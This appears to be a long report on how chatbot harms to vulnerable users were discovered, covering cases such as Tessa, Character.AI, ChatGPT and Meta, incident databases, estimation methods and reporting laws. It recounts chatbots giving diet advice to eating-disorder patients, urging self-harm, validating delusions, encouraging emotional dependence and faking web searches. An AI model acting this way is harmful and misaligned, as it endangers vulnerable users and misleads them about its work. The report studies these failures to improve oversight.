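In the table, an internal warning can come from staff or from a complaint that reached the company, since either gives someone there a chance to act. The discovery lag is the time from the first known harm or internal warning to the company's public acknowledgement, whether or not the company admitted fault. The last column shows in what sense the failure went unnoticed: nobody looked for it, a system recorded it but nobody read the record in time, or people noticed it and did not stop it.

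| Case | First known harm | First internal warning | Who made it public | Company acknowledgement | Discovery lag | Sense of "unnoticed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot | Not known | October 2022 | A former patient, May 2023 | May 2023 | 7 months | Nobody looked after an upgrade |
| Sewell Setzer and Character.AI | Death, February 2024 | Disputed | His mother, October 2024 | October 2024, no admission of fault | 8 months | Probably nobody looked |
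| ChatGPT and delusions | By March 2025 | March 2025 | Reporters, by June 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months | Leaders noticed, but investigators weren't looking |
| Meta's chatbot rules for minors | Not known | By April 2025 | Reuters, August 2025 | August 2025 | At least 4 months | People noticed |
| Character.AI chats in Kentucky's complaint | 2025 (alleged) | March 2025 | Kentucky's attorney general, October 2026 | None known | 19 months by October 2026 | Recorded, perhaps unread |
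| Gretchen Krueger's tests at OpenAI | Not known | About 2020 | Krueger, November 2025 | March 2023, in general terms | About 3 years | People noticed |
| Austin Gordon and ChatGPT | Death by October 2025 | None known | His mother, January 2026 | None known | Over a year so far | Not known |
| Emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 | Not known | April 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | July 2026 | 3 months | OpenAI found it after launch |
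| Replies about suicide, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None known | Before release | Anthropic, 2026 | 2026 | None known | Anthropic found it before launch |

Averaging these lags would make the companies look quicker to acknowledge failures than they were. Two cases have no known acknowledgement, so their lags are still growing, and averaging would mean leaving them out or guessing their final length. The starting dates are also debatable, especially for the oldest public scandal.

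### Tessa

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version they tested could give only prewritten replies, because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new replies. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would have refused.

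In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her a calorie limit and a weekly weight-loss target. She posted about it and sent NEDA screenshots. Within 24 hours NEDA took Tessa down and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful". Fortune reported that Tessa had been due to replace NEDA's helpline staff two days later, though NEDA's chief executive said afterwards that people had conflated two separate decisions.

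The one-day lag doesn't count an earlier report. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Somebody quickly removed the wording. Cass said it came from the prewritten script, but the researchers denied having written it. Cass also said the new feature was involved in an incident in early 2023, which NEDA reported and Cass fixed right away. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know what incident Cass meant.

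The lag is therefore seven months, a few months or one day, depending on which complaint counts as the first sign of the same failure and whose account of the second complaint is right. Seven months seems fairest, since Ostroff and Maxwell both objected to diet advice for people whose illness it can make worse. If Cass's account is right, the company had twice corrected a single answer without finding out what else Tessa might tell people. The researchers' tests couldn't help, because the chatbot they tested couldn't write its own replies.

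The bad advice was easy to reproduce. Gizmodo reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got the same weight-loss language as Maxwell before NEDA took Tessa offline. It also reported Maxwell's point that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received such advice. Cass declined to describe the early 2023 incident because doing so would involve a user's data. This suggests that Cass kept at least some conversations and may have been able to count the affected users.

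### Character.AI before and after the first lawsuit

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawsuit dates the death to February 28, though Harrison Dupré (2026) gives April in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Harrison Dupré reports that Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, and alleged that the chatbots' conversations with her son amounted to grooming and sexual abuse. Character.AI expressed condolences and announced new safety features but did not accept blame. The company and Google settled in January 2026, so the case will not establish what anyone at Character.AI knew.

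A grieving family needs part of that time to find the chats, hire a lawyer and prepare a complaint. Whether the company could have acted sooner depends on what it was looking for. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters found many chatbots devoted to suicide on the platform, including one that discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line. Many of these chatbots had public descriptions advertising skill in suicide prevention, so the company could have found them by searching its own catalog, without reading private conversations.

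The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI argues that the first warning came before the launch. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google, which allegedly declined to release them over safety concerns. Asked in 2023 why Google had held one back, Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Kentucky contends that the founders therefore knew the danger.

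Inconsistent dates in the complaint weaken this argument. The complaint describes the founders leaving Google to start the company after a controversy in June 2022, when a Google engineer said that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, but elsewhere it says they founded the company in 2021. They launched Character.AI in September 2022, after the controversy, so they could still have taken it into account. But general unease about chatbots is a much less useful warning than a complaint about a specific response.

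Character.AI received a complaint of that kind in March 2025. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that a user emailed the company's help center to say a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill kid and urged them to kill themselves. Kentucky's filing also cites other chats, which it dates to 2025, that allegedly encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. The email is the best candidate in the table for a failure that a company recorded but nobody read in time, though somebody may have read it and done nothing, or made a fix that nobody has disclosed.

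The public took even longer than the company to find out. Kentucky sued in January 2026 with many specific allegations blacked out, and filed the full version that October, 19 months after the email. The circumstances of the chats are still unclear. If investigators posing as users produced some of them, those chats show what the product would do, as a red-team exercise does, but not what happened to a real child.

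Character.AI meanwhile acted on the wider problem, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. The announcement came more than three years after launch and about a year after Garcia sued. Kentucky says children can still get in by entering a false birthdate. The company is not known to have acknowledged the emailed complaint.

Some of these discoveries also led to others. The Illinois Attorney General says that several states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit. That lawsuit, filed by one mother, therefore probably led to more public knowledge of the failures than its single row in the table covers.

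### Warnings inside OpenAI and Meta

Krueger's tests are the earliest internal discovery in the table. She tried OpenAI's technology around 2020. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, but other companies could build products on the underlying model. One of those products was Replika, whose users had begun to worry OpenAI's researchers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the app started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

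OpenAI stopped working with Replika, and in 2021 it prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. These steps addressed the sexual use of companion apps but not the guidance on eating disorders and suicide that had disturbed Krueger. OpenAI first clearly and publicly acknowledged a similar danger in March 2023, when its safety report on GPT-4 listed encouragement of self-harm among the things an early version could produce. Krueger's tests became public only when she spoke to the Times.

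The emails Sam Altman received in March 2025 warned specifically about delusions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that they "got it on our radar" as new behavior the company should pay attention to. By June, newspapers and websites were describing users' delusions in detail. In early August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A more generous count would end in May, when OpenAI mentioned mental health in its account of the April 2025 update.

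A less generous reader could start the clock earlier. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI's staff discussed how such models might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice feature told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended, and OpenAI took that seriously enough to begin its study with MIT. But these signs concerned attachment and odd behavior, and nobody could reasonably have deduced from them that ChatGPT would persuade a recruiter he had broken the world's encryption. A warning should start the clock only if it is specific enough for someone to check for the failure.

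A product can remain unsafe after its maker acknowledges a problem. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died by suicide after OpenAI's August statement and no later than October 2025. His mother's lawsuit, filed in January 2026, alleges that he had become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, which called itself his "digital father". On Valentine's Day 2024, he told the chatbot he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied that it appreciated him too. In 2025 it replied, "I love you too." ChatGPT had much more information about him by then, so the two replies aren't a controlled comparison. But a company could easily test each new version before release by sending it the same sentence with and without a long chat history and comparing the answers.

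Meta's case is unusual because the failure was in the company's own rules for what its chatbots could say. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document containing these rules, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. They allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were a mistake and removed them.

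A chatbot that flirted with a child in the permitted way would have passed any test of whether it followed Meta's rules. Only someone applying an outside standard, such as a clinician's or a parent's, would have identified the reply as a failure. Meta also can't have overlooked the subject entirely, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that employees were worried about sexual role-play with underage users. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but tightened some restrictions. The lag was at least four months, and could have been longer because the date of the first employee warning is uncertain.

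### Failures that companies found themselves

The failures in the last two rows of the table are the least dramatic, and no lawsuit or newspaper revealed them. Anthropic found the problem with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. If its change to the system prompt worked, nobody was harmed and reporters had little to find.

OpenAI discovered the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4 by checking its own forecasts. Williams and colleagues filed their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then measured real conversations from the second and third weeks after launch and first looked at the results on April 21. They reported the increase in July.

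An outsider probably couldn't have discovered that increase. Even after it, only about one in 3,000 replies encouraged unhealthy reliance, and outsiders can't get a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. People outside a company are well placed to find a single terrible conversation, because someone who loved the user may read it, but almost no one except the company can detect a change in the rate of a rare failure.

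A company that knows about a failure can still miss it the next time. OpenAI already knew about the sham web searches in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think the main reason was that their simulation differed from ChatGPT's live system. This failure didn't involve vulnerable users, but it suggests that a clean result before launch can depend heavily on technical details of the test.

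### What the incident databases record

No public dataset shows what share of chatbot failures are found before launch. The study by Williams and colleagues comes closest, because it compares predictions with later behavior across several releases. It covered nine kinds of prohibited content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. Replaying real conversations correctly predicted whether the failure rate would rise or fall in 20 of them, and OpenAI's conventional tests did so in 16. These figures measure how well each method forecast known failures, not how many failures it discovered, and most of the forecasts were reconstructed after the models were already in use.

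Public incident databases have the opposite limitation, since they collect harms but record little about the tests. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, gathers news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's key fields, which include the incident date, each news report's date and authors, and the person who submitted the report. A researcher could use the dates to calculate how long the press took to report a case. No listed field records who first noticed the failure or whether the company already knew.

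The submitters are also unrepresentative of the public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven of them had supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents, so its coverage depends heavily on what a few people come across. AIAAIC, another database, doesn't record submitters. Its "media trigger" field may help explain why a story became news, but that can happen long after an employee has raised the problem.

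*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, including the Setzer case. It draws on both databases and on a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. For the 188 incidents that did not come from the OECD, the source usually gives only the year, so an eight-month lag would often not show up.

Most of the harm in their collection appeared alongside misuse, weak governance or the setting in which people used the AI, and less often alongside a defect in the model. The researchers conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the harms children most often suffer. They may be right, but their data can't show how well the tests work, because the collection includes only cases that became public. A defect that a test caught and a company repaired would be missing. The researchers also call their findings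 about causes provisional, because the people coding the incidents agreed only moderately on the causes.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database with some double-counting probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. This helps in estimating the scale of harm, but not the ratio of public incidents to private discoveries, which could be almost anything because the number of private discoveries is unknown.

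Companies that invite outsiders to report flaws could supply one of the missing numbers by publishing how many valid reports described flaws their staff had not already found. Only the companies can count these, because doing so requires the staff's own list of known flaws.

### Why public cases exaggerate the outsiders' share

Outsiders published most of the cases in the table, but this is weak evidence of who finds most failures. A company has few reasons to announce a problem that it fixed before anyone outside saw it, while a family with a lawsuit or a newspaper with a story has strong reasons to publish.

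Two imaginary companies show how misleading the public record can be. At one, staff find 80 failures before launch and publish two of them. At the other, staff find only five and also publish two. Outsiders then find ten more at each company. The public sees 12 failures at each, 83% of them found by outsiders. Counting the unpublished failures, outsiders found 11% of the known failures at the first company (10 of 90) and 67% at the second (10 of 15). Nobody outside could tell that the first company has a good testing program and the second a poor one.

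The same bias affects what the public knows about internal warnings. If an employee raises a concern and the company fixes the problem, nobody sues or asks for the emails. If the concern turns out to be mistaken, it is even less likely to become news. The warnings that become public mostly came before a disaster, which makes it look as though companies nearly always ignore their staff. Krueger's tests show that someone at OpenAI noticed a real danger, but not how many other concerns her colleagues raised that year or how many of those were right.

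Other harms are missing from both the companies' lists and the public's. A user who is content with a delusion doesn't complain, and if they live alone, perhaps nobody else reads the chats. Gordon's story is known in such detail because his mother's lawyers could quote years of his conversations, but some users delete theirs. These unreported harms could outnumber the known ones, and nobody can count them by adding up reported cases.

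### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without seeing them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the lake's fish.

The same reasoning could apply to chatbot failures. If a company's staff find 20 failures, outsiders find 15, and five are on both lists, then staff had found a third of the outsiders' failures. If they also found a third of all failures, the total is three times 20, or 60. In general,

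estimated total = (found by staff × found by outsiders) / found by both

In this example, the two groups together have found 30 different failures (20 + 15 − 5), which leaves an estimated 30 still to be found. The estimated total of 60 is very rough because the overlap is small. It would be 75 with four shared failures instead of five, and 50 with six. Its standard error is about 19.

The larger difficulty is that the method assumes independence, meaning that a failure staff have found is as likely as any other to appear on the outsiders' list. With chatbots, this assumption is doubtful for two reasons, which push the estimate in opposite directions.

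An estimate of total failures based on the overlap between two lists will be too low if some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a chatbot has 20 conspicuous failures, like the extravagant flattery that testers and users both noticed in April 2025, and 80 subtle ones, like encouragement that harms only one person in a thousand. Staff find 16 of the conspicuous failures and four of the subtle ones, while outsiders find 11 and four. Both lists consist mainly of conspicuous failures, so they would share about nine. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives a total of 33 (20 × 15 / 9), when the true number is 100.

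The other reason is that a company tries to fix the failures its staff find, whereas a fisherman puts the marked fish back in the lake. Say a chatbot has 60 failures, and staff find 20 and fix 16 of those before launch. Outsiders then find a quarter of the remaining 44, or 11. On average, only one of those 11 would be among the four that staff had found but not fixed. The formula would then give 220 (20 × 11 / 1), almost four times the true number, so fixing failures before launch makes the company look worse.

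A company could reduce the first error by making separate estimates for conspicuous and subtle failures, if it could tell them apart in advance. It could reduce the second by giving outside testers the same unrepaired model that its staff had examined. Neither remedy would reveal a failure that both groups were bound to miss, such as one that begins after months of daily conversation when nobody tests for more than an evening. Someone would also have to decide when two reports describe the same failure, and the dispute over Tessa's early complaints suggests that this would sometimes be difficult.

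No AI company publishes the list of internal findings needed for the calculation. A regulator or auditor with access to that list could at least check what share of the public failures were already on it. That share would be informative even if nobody trusted the estimated total.

### The comparison with medicines

Medicines also reach the public with undiscovered harms. In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had prompted at least one serious safety action. The 123 actions were three withdrawals, 61 new warnings of the most prominent kind and 59 public safety notices. Among the affected treatments, the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

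Part of the explanation is sample size, which also limits red teams. Most of the main trials behind drug approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so a trial that finds no cases of a side effect can't rule out that it affects three people in 1,000. If a heavily regulated industry with clinical trials can miss side effects this way, nobody should expect a chatbot company to find every rare harm before launch, and OpenAI's five months might even look quick.

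Chatbot companies have less excuse than drug companies for missing harm to their users. A drug company often learns of a side effect only if a doctor connects it with the drug and reports it. A chatbot company runs every conversation on its own computers, so OpenAI could have looked for delusions in its users' chats at any time in spring 2025, subject to its privacy rules. A chatbot company can also withdraw a bad version in a day, without having to recall a product from people's homes.

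Researchers running drug trials also look for harm from the start. They usually enroll people who have the illness, compare those who get the drug with a similar group who don't, and record what goes wrong in both. OpenAI's A/B tests had comparison groups, but they recorded which replies people liked. Drug trials can also miss harms, since they often exclude patients who are frail or suicidal, and Downing and colleagues found that safety actions after approval were more common for psychiatric drugs.

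Chatbot companies have the harder job in another respect, because their products change more often. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and replaced it as the default within 15 months of its release. If a harm took 4.2 years to discover, almost nobody would still be using the model that caused it. The company would have to find out whether its newer models caused the same harm, and each update could introduce new harms.

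The 4.2 years run from a drug's approval to the regulator's action, so they don't measure how long it took to discover a problem, either. The first injury may have come well after approval, and someone may have suspected a problem long before the regulator acted. Drugs that proved too dangerous in trials never reached the market and are not among the 222, so the study can't be used to work out what share of all harmful effects the trials caught. But Downing and colleagues knew how many treatments had been approved, and could calculate what proportion later had safety problems. For chatbots, nobody outside the companies has a complete list of the versions that people have used.

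## How outside reports reach companies, and what the law requires

An outsider can report what a chatbot did to a friend or relative without having a complete list of its versions. One report can be enough to start an investigation if the right person at the company reads it, but the people closest to the harm are often the least likely to send one.

### Why the people harmed seldom report it

The above-average ratings from Claude users with false beliefs suggest that people with delusions seldom see anything to complain about. Flattery can also affect people who aren't ill. A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), describes a study by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made participants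 more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. It also made them trust the chatbot more, and people seldom report a chatbot they trust.

Children may hide their chats or not mention them. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse describes a letter Governor Kathy Hochul received from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. He had told a chatbot about his intentions but had never told his parents.

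Relatives who do see the danger are more likely to call a doctor or the police than a technology company. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that he had contacted a conscious being inside OpenAI's software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned violence. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, though it later urged him to seek help. A complaint form would not have helped his father in that emergency. He called the police that day, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation, and officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

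Many families read the chats only after a death, when a report can protect other users but not the person they lost.

### Where a report stops

The easiest way to report a bad reply is the thumbs-down button, but companies normally combine the ratings, and a low rating doesn't distinguish a dangerous reply from one that was merely dull. A support form lets people explain what happened, but the agent who reads it may deal mostly with passwords and billing and may not know whom to tell about a psychiatric crisis. Allan Brooks's appeals to OpenAI got no further than support. An email to the chief executive can bypass the support desk, as the messages to Sam Altman did in March 2025, but somebody still has to find the conversations that prompted it and change the product.

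Better handling of complaints need not be expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or a relative, reports serious harm each week, and that each report takes 15 minutes to read. Reading those 8,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time staff. Reading every account flagged for psychosis or mania would take about 2,800 staff. After studying Brooks's case, Steven Adler recommended several changes, including proper staffing of support teams.

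Attorneys general from 42 states have asked AI companies for more than that. The committee's analysis lists their requests, which include logging incidents publicly, responding to the most dangerous outputs within about 24 hours, and telling users when they may have been exposed to harmful sycophancy or delusions. They also asked companies to count complaints about sycophancy, publish the totals, and test their complaint channels.

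Publishing complaint totals might have shortened the five months it took to discover the problem of ChatGPT and delusions. If OpenAI had sorted its complaints every month, the strange emails of March 2025 could have appeared as a new category in April. But the attorneys general made these requests in a letter, which isn't legally binding.

They also asked for protected channels for employees and contractors. With a protected way to reach a regulator, staff could report problems without waiting for a journalist to contact them. Staff gave some of the earliest known warnings, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI refer to whistleblowers.

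### What outside researchers can and cannot find out

Researchers can test any chatbot that the public can use. Liao and colleagues held all 960 simulated crisis conversations through public interfaces, so their results reflect system prompts and other product features that a test of the model alone would miss. But they warn that companies update companion apps without public version numbers. A company can respond to a report by saying it has already replaced the version that failed, and outsiders can't easily check.

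Researchers can also ask people to donate their chats. The collection behind DelusionEval contains 391,562 messages, enough to show in detail how a chatbot reinforced its users' beliefs. Moore and colleagues released only conversation histories of up to 20 messages, because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. Some of the failures they found become more common in long conversations, so the release leaves out the data that outsiders most need.

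Neither method measures how often a failure happens in real use. Suppose people donate 50 conversations in which a chatbot endorsed a delusion. The failure rate would be at least 50% if the chatbot had 100 conversations with delusional users, but could be as low as 0.005% if it had a million. Only the company can count the conversations that nobody donated, including those in which the chatbot responded well.

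The committee analyzed an earlier version of the California bill, which would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized totals from safety audits. The final law omits this provision. Even those totals would have shown failure rates only if the auditors had measured them.

### Treating chatbot failures like software flaws

Many AI companies also discourage outside testing through legal restrictions, and researchers can lose their accounts for probing a model. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal to change this. Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues made it in a 2025 paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, and it has three parts:

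- Outsiders would use a standard flaw report, with the details a company needs to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is.
- Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules such as protecting users' privacy.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would collect known flaws and track what developers do about them. It could also warn other companies, because models trained on similar data can share a flaw.

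The proposal borrows from software security, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and often pay them a "bug bounty". Researchers usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the deadline gives the company a reason to act. By contrast, Longpre says that people who find flaws in AI either email the developer and hear nothing back, or post them on social media. Brooks did get replies to his emails, though they were largely generic, and users exposed the April 2025 flattery by posting examples of it.

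A chatbot failure is harder to report than most security flaws because the company may not be able to reproduce it. If a reply goes wrong 5% of the time, a company that repeats the conversation ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95^10). It would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The report may also have to include weeks of private messages, and the company may have withdrawn the model.

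Reports of chatbots failing vulnerable users, however, need less secrecy than reports of security flaws, which can help criminals if published before the flaws are fixed. Few people would misuse the news that a chatbot praises users for stopping their medication, so a clearinghouse could usually publish such reports quickly, while withholding those that show how to extract dangerous instructions.

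Shared disclosure might have helped most with Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot. If other clinicians had been able to read Monika Ostroff's October 2022 report about its dieting advice, one of them might have tested Tessa more thoroughly before Sharon Maxwell did seven months later.

The proposal would do less for people who don't recognize the harm. Unlike a security researcher, a man in a manic episode doesn't enjoy finding flaws or know where to report them. Legal protection for testers would help him mainly by letting researchers look for flaws on his behalf.

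There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the proposal. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs and supports the idea, points to one it supported with Anthropic. Anthropic's bounties in 2024 and 2025 focused on universal jailbreaks, ways to get past a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects. They did not pay people to find replies that encourage a delusion. Longpre's team planned a prototype website for reports and was discussing a pilot of the clearinghouse in April 2025, but companies can ignore both unless they face legal or customer pressure to take part.

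### What the law requires companies to report

As of December 2026, most of the relevant duties either haven't begun or don't require companies to report individual failures.

| Rule | What a company must report, and to whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 1, 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Known self-harm or death linked to a chatbot, to the child's parent where practicable | From July 1, 2027 |
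| California, Adam's Law | Summaries of child safety audits, to the attorney general and the public | First audits due by January 1, 2029 |
| New York, 2025 law | No incident reports | In force |
| New York, 2026 law | No incident reports, but the public can complain to the attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2, 2025 |
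| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Originally August 2, 2026, with a delay proposed |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Answers to the commission's questions | Began September 2025 |

### California's yearly count of referrals

SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. The law's definition also covers a general chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

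*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and to describe its protocols. The state will publish the data. The bill doesn't require a company to report a death, a complaint or a harmful reply.

The number of referrals could easily mislead readers. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users in a suicidal crisis. One recognizes 90% of them and issues 90,000 referrals, while the other recognizes 30% and issues 30,000. The second company appears to have fewer users in crisis because its chatbot misses more of them.

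An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would at least have measured the product's behavior. That version would also have required regular independent audits.

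SB 243 would not have brought the failure in Adam Raine's case to light any sooner. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If each of these counted as a referral, they would have been a small part of a very large total, which would not have shown that anything was wrong. If the law's yearly reporting schedule had already applied, the figures for 2025 would have been due in July 2026, 11 months after his parents sued.

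### Adam's Law

California added stronger rules for children in September 2026. Under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, a company that allows children to use its companion chatbot must have a public channel for third parties to report safety incidents. Relatives, teachers and researchers could use it. The attorney general must open a separate complaint channel by January 1, 2028.

A California State Senate press release says the attorney general oversees the incident reporting mechanism. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), neither requires companies to forward the reports they receive nor sets a deadline for answering them. Lawmakers also dropped a provision that would have let people see reports submitted by others.

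The channel might have helped the user who emailed Character.AI in March 2025 about a chatbot that urged them to kill themselves, because reports sent through a dedicated channel are more likely to reach safety staff than those sent to a general help center. But the requirement applies only to companies that allow child users. Character.AI now bars minors from open-ended chats, so its new owner may not have to provide a channel for that service, even though Kentucky says children can still get in.

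Companies must also act when they learn of a crisis. If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chats, it must notify a parent where practicable, and it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This could save a family months of trying to recover them. The company doesn't have to notify the state.

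These duties depend on what the company has determined or knows. The Raine complaint alleges 377 automated flags for self-harm. If nobody read them, a court would have to decide whether the flags alone meant that the company "knew."

The testing requirement is more promising because it applies even when a company knows of no harm. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot for children, a company must assess the chatbot's risks, summarize its evaluation results and document how it reduces the risks it finds. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from giving disproportionate flattery or encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support. A company preparing an update like HH would therefore have a strong reason to test for sycophancy. However, it could argue that a change in personality was not a "substantial modification", which the law defines as a material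 change in functionality or performance.

Independent auditors will check whether companies follow these rules, usually every two years. A company must publish a high-level summary of each audit, but full reports sent to the attorney general will be confidential. These audits are too infrequent to catch an update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days, though an auditor could later find that nobody had tested it.

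### New York's two laws

New York's 2025 law, now in force, requires an AI companion to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. It also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). But companies don't have to report how well their detection works, so a regulator would usually need a complaint or an investigation to learn that it had failed.

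The law might not cover every general-purpose chatbot either. It defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

The second law covers a wider range of chatbots but protects only minors. From January 2027, companies may not offer minors chatbots that flatter them, claim human emotions, promote self-harm or encourage secrecy. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behavior is unclear.

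The attorney general will run a website for complaints. Such a site might have shortened the 19 months between the Character.AI user's email and its public disclosure, because someone outside the company would have had a copy. It would not have helped Brooks, an adult in Canada.

One provision of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) could make detection harder. It prohibits chatbot features that use information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. This protects children from chatbots that exploit what they confided earlier. But if a teenager mentions suicide on Monday, a message on Wednesday may look harmless without that context. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a separate safety monitor. California avoids much of this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

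### The EU AI Act and the Federal Trade Commission

The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o.

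Under a separate duty, providers of high-risk AI systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. The Act originally set its main high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. Ordinary companion chatbots are not usually on the high-risk list, so this timetable matters less for them than the duty on powerful models.

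The EU rules come closest to requiring companies to report the failures in the best-known cases, but the duty applies only once a company learns about the harm and connects it with its model. OpenAI, for example, denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. If it first learned of his death from the lawsuit, a duty to report would have started too late to shorten the time it took to discover the failure. A report to the AI Office also might not become public. The rules would help more when a user or relative has told the company about a hospitalization and support staff recognize that it may be a serious incident.

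In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2025). It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they test for and monitor harm. This kind of inquiry can produce a public report or lead to enforcement, but it doesn't create a continuing duty to report incidents.

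The inquiry began after OpenAI had acknowledged the problem with delusions, so it could not have shortened that delay. The same questions six months earlier might have, because OpenAI would have had to explain that its investigators were not searching conversations for psychological distress. A company that never looks for incidents can truthfully report none, but it would have to admit it had not looked if asked about its methods. The public may wait years for the answers, though. The commission demanded information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

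### Objections to mandatory reporting

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of Adam's Law too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would cost startups disproportionately. A startup may have no lawyer or clinician on staff, while OpenAI can spread the expense over hundreds of millions of users.

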